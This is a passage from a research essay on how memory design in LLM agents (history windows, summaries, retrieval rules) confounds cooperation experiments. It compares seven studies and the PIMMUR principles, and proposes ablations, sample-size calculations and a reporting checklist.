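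But this argument supports a claim about the agent tested, while the headlines were about Claude and Grok. Readers use those models in chat windows with no lasting memory, in programming tools that summarize long sessions, and in products that other companies build. A result produced by a model and its memory together applies in those settings only if the behaviour stays similar when the memory changes. Someone who chose Gemma because it always cooperated with one visible round would see its cooperation rate fall to 70% with two, while the model they rejected would have reached 99%.

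The reply also doesn't help anyone who has to fix the problem. Suppose a company finds that its agent keeps punishing customers for old disputes. If the cause is a retrieval rule that returns the worst memory every time, an engineer could change the rule in an afternoon. If the model retaliates whatever it reads, the company needs a different model or more training. The joint result is the same in both cases, so the company can't tell from it which repair will work.

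Another difficulty is that an agent's weights may stay fixed for months while its memory grows every day, so the combination of weights and memory that passed a test no longer exists a week later. Alisch and colleagues warn, in the context of security, that a constraint proven at deployment may become brittle as the agent updates its memory. A joint result therefore applies to an agent with a certain amount and kind of experience. The nine quiet days in the Claude town, also a joint result, didn't predict the next eight.

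Companies also replace models and keep the memories, so a new model may start work with years of notes about customers and partners that the old model wrote. Testing each model with its own notes doesn't cover this combination. When Alisch and colleagues combined one agent's persona with another's memory, the resulting agents ended up about halfway between the two originals. But a model reading its predecessor's account of a feud could turn out more forgiving than either model with its own notes, or less forgiving than either.

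## Testing and reporting memory in cooperation studies

To predict how a new model would behave with its predecessor's notes, an experimenter has to vary the model and the memory separately. Other researchers can check that work only if they know what each agent could read, which some published studies explain much more fully than others.

### What seven studies disclose

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, where five agents draw on a shared resource and lose it if they take too much. Most models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%.

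Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, paired agents at random. One agent in each pair could give up some of its resources, and the other received twice that amount. After the final round, the better-performing half of the agents survived into a new generation, whose prompts included strategies from the previous one.

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) gives five agents a limited supply of energy. Agents spend energy on every token they generate, earn it by answering exam questions, and can donate it to each other. An agent with no energy left stops until another agent donates some.

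| Study | How much of the past agents see | What the record contains | How the program selects or condenses it | What the study compares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Piatti and colleagues | In the public code | In the public code | In the public code | Models, communication |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Traces of the current game only | The recipient's reputation and resources | No rule among the listed prompt contents | Generations of agents |
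| Tewolde and colleagues | Usually 3 rounds | Moves, or points from matches with others | Latest rounds | Fixed and changing partners, windows |
| Liu and colleagues | 0 to 80 rounds | Both players' moves and the agent's payoff | Latest rounds | Windows, record contents, written reasoning |
| Hishiki and colleagues | 0 to 3 encounters per neighbour | Moves and payoffs | Latest encounters with each current neighbour | Windows, models, personalities |
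| Faulkner and colleagues | 10 memories | Votes, harvests, agendas, conversation, reflections | Recency and the current phase | Types of leadership |
| Hansen and colleagues | 10 of the agent's own rounds, 5 of each other agent's | Actions, outcomes, donations received | Latest rounds | Goals, with and without memory |

Five of the seven rows give the amount of memory as a number, and four of those five studies also vary it. Retrieval rules are harder to determine. Faulkner and colleagues write in the main text that prompts include an agent's "most salient memories", which sounds like the importance scores in *Generative Agents*. But their program picks memories by recency and phase, so someone who read only the main text could easily get the rule wrong.

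Readers can answer most questions about GovSim from its public code, which must contain every rule that builds the prompt. But they also need to know which version of the code produced a given result. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) links to both the original code and its own repository.

A description of the memory in Vallinder and Hughes's game needs to include the agents' strategies as well as the history window. The program clears the traces of past rounds between games, but each donation prompt includes the donor's strategy, and later generations inherit strategies from earlier ones. An agent could therefore follow a rule its predecessors wrote about cheats without having any record of who cheated them.

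### An ablation that removed the whole memory

Hansen and colleagues tested the effect of memory directly by deleting all history from the prompts. The share of hard questions the agents chose rose from 38% to 57% when each agent's goal was to maximize its own energy, and from 36% to 58% when the goal was to maximize the group's energy. The researchers conclude that agents use past results to judge risk. This is plausible, since an agent without a record can't see that it has just failed three hard questions in a row.

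Donations are closer to cooperation, but the paper doesn't discuss how they changed. The published action rates and survival times imply that agents with the group goal made about 13 donations per run with memory and about 7 without it. Memory may have made these agents more generous, but the evidence is weak because each condition had only five runs, and the donations that individual agents received varied widely between runs with memory.

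Even a reliable difference would be hard to interpret, because the deletion removed both an agent's own history and everyone else's, and also shortened the prompt. Donations might have fallen because agents could no longer see who had helped them or what had worked for them, or because a shorter prompt changed how they reasoned. Removing one history at a time, with filler to keep the prompt length constant, would help separate these explanations.

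### The memory requirement in PIMMUR

*The PIMMUR Principles* proposes six requirements for simulations of social behaviour, whose initials give the paper its name.

| Principle | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Profile | Agents differ from one another |
| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to statistics that the researcher supplies |
| Memory | Agents keep and update what they learn over time |
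| Minimal control | Prompts don't steer agents towards the expected result |
| Unawareness | Agents can't work out the hypothesis |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on people |

In a first set of 39 papers, the researchers found that 35 broke at least one principle. They then reviewed 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. They showed the studies' instructions to six recent models, which identified the purpose of the experiment 65% of the time on average. The models also judged that about half of the instructions steered agents too much, compared with 41% for the 29 studies of cooperation, reciprocity and trust.

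The audit also shows that reports are often incomplete. Even after the researchers excluded studies that provided neither prompts nor a link to code, some links led to empty repositories and some printed prompts were partial. The researchers left missing items out of their calculations and warn that their compliance rates are therefore upper bounds. Suppose that out of 100 studies, 50 meet a requirement, 30 don't, and 20 don't give enough information. This method gives 50 out of 80, or 63%, although the true figure could be as low as 50%.

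A study fails the memory criterion if each agent acts only once, or if agents keep no past interactions or other state between rounds. It passes if the program keeps the exact text, retrieves stored memories, maintains a structured state, or combines these. This criterion is more lenient than the paper's own definition, under which agents should internalize information and re-express it, because a study can pass by keeping an exact transcript even though nothing requires the agents to internalize it.

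The requirement usefully rules out studies whose agents never see the past and so can't retaliate for earlier defections. But it doesn't solve the attribution problem, because memory designs that meet it can produce opposite results. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99% of decisions with one visible round and 12% with 40. A researcher who used either design could meet the requirement and still attribute the result to the model's character.

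A researcher who follows the paper's example would also be choosing a particular memory design. Its framework gives each agent a buffer of recent interactions and a layer that turns experiences into long-term beliefs. Agents also write a one-sentence impression of everyone they talk to. These are forms of summarization and reflection, so an impression could easily mention a defection without the apology.

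The paper's own repeat experiments don't isolate memory either. One measured how often three agents' opinions of each other settled into the patterns that a theory of social balance predicts. The rate fell from 61% to 34% when the researchers gave the agents personalities and had them infer relationships from conversation instead of reading them as labels. The researchers attribute much of the fall to agents no longer recognizing the theory. But the change also replaced an exact record of relationships with the agents' own interpretations, so memory design may have contributed.

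Finally, the principles are meant for simulations of human society. The paper excludes studies only of how groups of machines behave, and many of the cooperation experiments described here are of that kind. Those experiments need a test that separates the effects of memory from the effects of the model, whether or not their agents remember as people do.

### An ablation, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a rolling summary makes agents more forgiving than an exact record does. Two copies of a model play 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The program forces one copy to defect in round 20, so that every game contains a defection the other copy can forgive. The copy that defected can cooperate again afterwards, unlike the constant defector in *Strategic Amnesia*.

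The researcher first runs two models with both memory designs, which makes four conditions. If the summary raises cooperation by 20 points in both models, the researcher can report a memory effect. If it raises cooperation in one model and lowers it in the other, as an extra round of history did for Gemma and Scout, the researcher has to name the model in any claim about the summary.

Prompt length is the next problem. At 20 tokens a round, the exact record reaches about 4,000 tokens by the end of the game, while the summary might have 100. A third version of the program could add neutral text to the summary until both prompts are equally long.

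| Comparison | What it tests |
| --- | --- |
| Summary against padded summary | The effect of length |
| Padded summary against exact record | The effect of what the record contains |

Irrelevant text can distract a model, so padding isn't perfectly neutral. Testing two kinds of padding, such as weather reports and blank entries, would show whether the choice affects the results.

The two designs might also differ in how easily the model recognizes the game. A list of 200 moves looks much more like a textbook prisoner's dilemma than a short paragraph about a partner does. *The PIMMUR Principles* recommends asking models to guess an experiment's purpose before running it. The researcher should do this with prompts from both designs, since a difference in recognition could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of memory.

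In full games, the effect of how the model reads its record is mixed with the effect of how its earlier choices have changed that record. To separate them, the researcher can save histories from all four conditions and replay them. Each memory design processes the same true history, the model makes one decision, and the program discards the answer so that it can't affect what comes next. Here is an invented set of results for a single model.

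| | Exact record | Summary | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full games | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| Replays of the same histories | 55% | 65% | 10 points |

When both memory designs cover the same history, the summary raises cooperation by 10 points. The other 30 points accumulate during the game, as each extra act of cooperation gives the partner a more cooperative record to respond to. The replayed histories have to include both peaceful games and long conflicts, because a model may respond the same way to both designs when the history contains no defections.

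Replays also help when the model writes its own summaries. Researchers can give each of two models the other's summaries, much as Alisch and colleagues exchanged memories between agents. If both models forgive more after reading model A's summaries than after reading model B's, part of model A's apparent forgiveness comes from how it writes summaries.

All this requires researchers to save the exact text the model receives at each decision, and the rest of the memory store. Without the prompts, nobody can tell whether an agent forgave a defection or had no record of it. Saved prompts would also show whether an ablation removed more than intended, which is a concern with Zhu and colleagues' test of reflection. Saving complete copies of the agents, as Alisch and colleagues did at 11 points over 65 hours, lets researchers test a copy without adding the test to the original agent's experience.

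The researcher then has to repeat whole games, not just decisions within a game. Alisch and colleagues ran the same world ten times and found that 32 of 37 measures were stable from one run to the next. The other five, including how strongly agents preferred contacts from their own region, were unstable, so a single run could have been misleading on those. Repetition doesn't show that a result will hold with a different language model or set-up, though. The same pairs of agents formed lasting relationships in several runs more often than the stricter of two chance models predicted, but only with the original language model and set-up.

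### How many runs are enough

A 200-round game between two agents contains 400 decisions, and one early defection can affect all the decisions after it. Because these decisions aren't independent, it is safer to calculate one cooperation rate per game and treat each game as one observation.

The number of games needed in each condition is then approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

δ (delta) is the difference the researcher wants to detect, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation between runs, both in percentage points. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a difference of δ if it exists.

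The table applies this to a difference of 10 points. The last column is for an interaction of 10 points, where changing the memory affects one model by 10 points more than the other. Detecting an interaction takes twice as many runs per condition because it combines the random variation of four averages instead of two.

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per condition to detect a difference | Runs per condition to detect an interaction |
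| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 4 | 8 |
| 15 points | 36 | 71 |
| 47 points | 347 | 693 |

The formula gives slightly too low a number for very small samples, so the 4 in the first row should be about 6. The 47 in the last row is the spread Liu and colleagues found for GPT-OSS-120B in one setting of the traveler's dilemma.

With three runs per condition, as in that study, and a standard deviation of 15 points, the formula gives a smallest detectable difference of about 34 points, and the true figure is higher. Three runs are therefore enough to establish a drop like GPT-OSS-20B's from 92% to 21%, provided the standard deviation is no more than 15 points, but too few to tell whether Mistral-7B's three-point drop in the trust game was real.

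The standard deviation is hard to know in advance. For GPT-OSS-20B in the public goods game at k = 80, Liu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.4 points in one set of runs and 22.3 in another. The formula gives less than one run per condition with the first figure and 78 with the second. A pilot of three runs can therefore be badly misleading, and a cautious researcher would plan for more variation than the pilot shows.

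When some games end in steady cooperation and others in steady defection, the average cooperation rate doesn't describe either group, so it is better to count how many games end each way. About 20 games per condition would be enough to detect a rise from 50% to 90% in the share that end in cooperation.

Replays need far fewer model calls than full games. Detecting a 10-point difference in replies to one fixed history takes about 390 replies per condition, with one call per reply. The 36 full games in the middle row of the table would take 14,400 calls per condition. The 390 replies only measure behavior after that one history, so a researcher would want to cover many histories, which would take more replies in total. Replays are still a sensible first test, with full games reserved for effects that build up over time.

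### What to report, and what it costs

Capability testing offers a good example of reporting results with more than one memory design. In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's context management. (The 98.6% in the opening section also came from the second kind of harness, at the same reasoning effort as the 62.7% run.) Readers can use the first score to compare models under common rules, and the second to see what this model can do with memory designed by its developer.

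Cooperation researchers could do the same by running a shared baseline, such as an exact record of the last ten rounds, alongside the memory design they want to study. This would also fill a gap in existing advice. Taillandier and colleagues say that exploratory simulations should give the same broad pattern with different random seeds, reworded prompts and other models. They don't mention other memory designs, even though a result that disappears when the memory window grows by one round is at least as fragile as one that disappears when the prompt changes slightly.

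A short reporting list would cover most of what this kind of research needs.

| What to report | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| How much of the past agents see, and what happens when the record outgrows it | A sentence or two |
| One complete prompt from late in a game | A page in the appendix |
| The rules and prompts for deletion, retrieval, summarization and reflection, with the code version | Some preparation, since the code already contains them |
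| Which model wrote each memory | One sentence |
| The text that reached the model at each decision | About 4 megabytes per 200-round game |
| The result of every run, not just the average | One extra table |
| Results with the shared baseline memory | Up to twice as many runs |

The storage figure assumes 400 prompts of about 2,500 tokens each, at four characters per token. The first six items are easy to include, so there is little reason to leave them out.

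Extra runs are the main expense. Fully testing an interaction takes 71 runs in each of four conditions, or 284 games and 113,600 model calls. That is manageable with a small model but could be expensive with a frontier one. Open-ended worlds cost far more. Alisch and colleagues used 32 H100 AI chips to run 50 agents for about 700 hours in total. A project that can't afford this could still report the items that cost little and describe its result as a finding about one model with one memory design.

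If a company's software returns the condensed history in encrypted form, researchers can't publish the text that the model worked from. They can still report that the software condensed the history and when it did so, and repeat part of the experiment with a summary they can read. When agents deal with real customers, their memories may contain private information. Researchers could instead publish the memory rules and some invented histories, and let others test the same agent on those histories.
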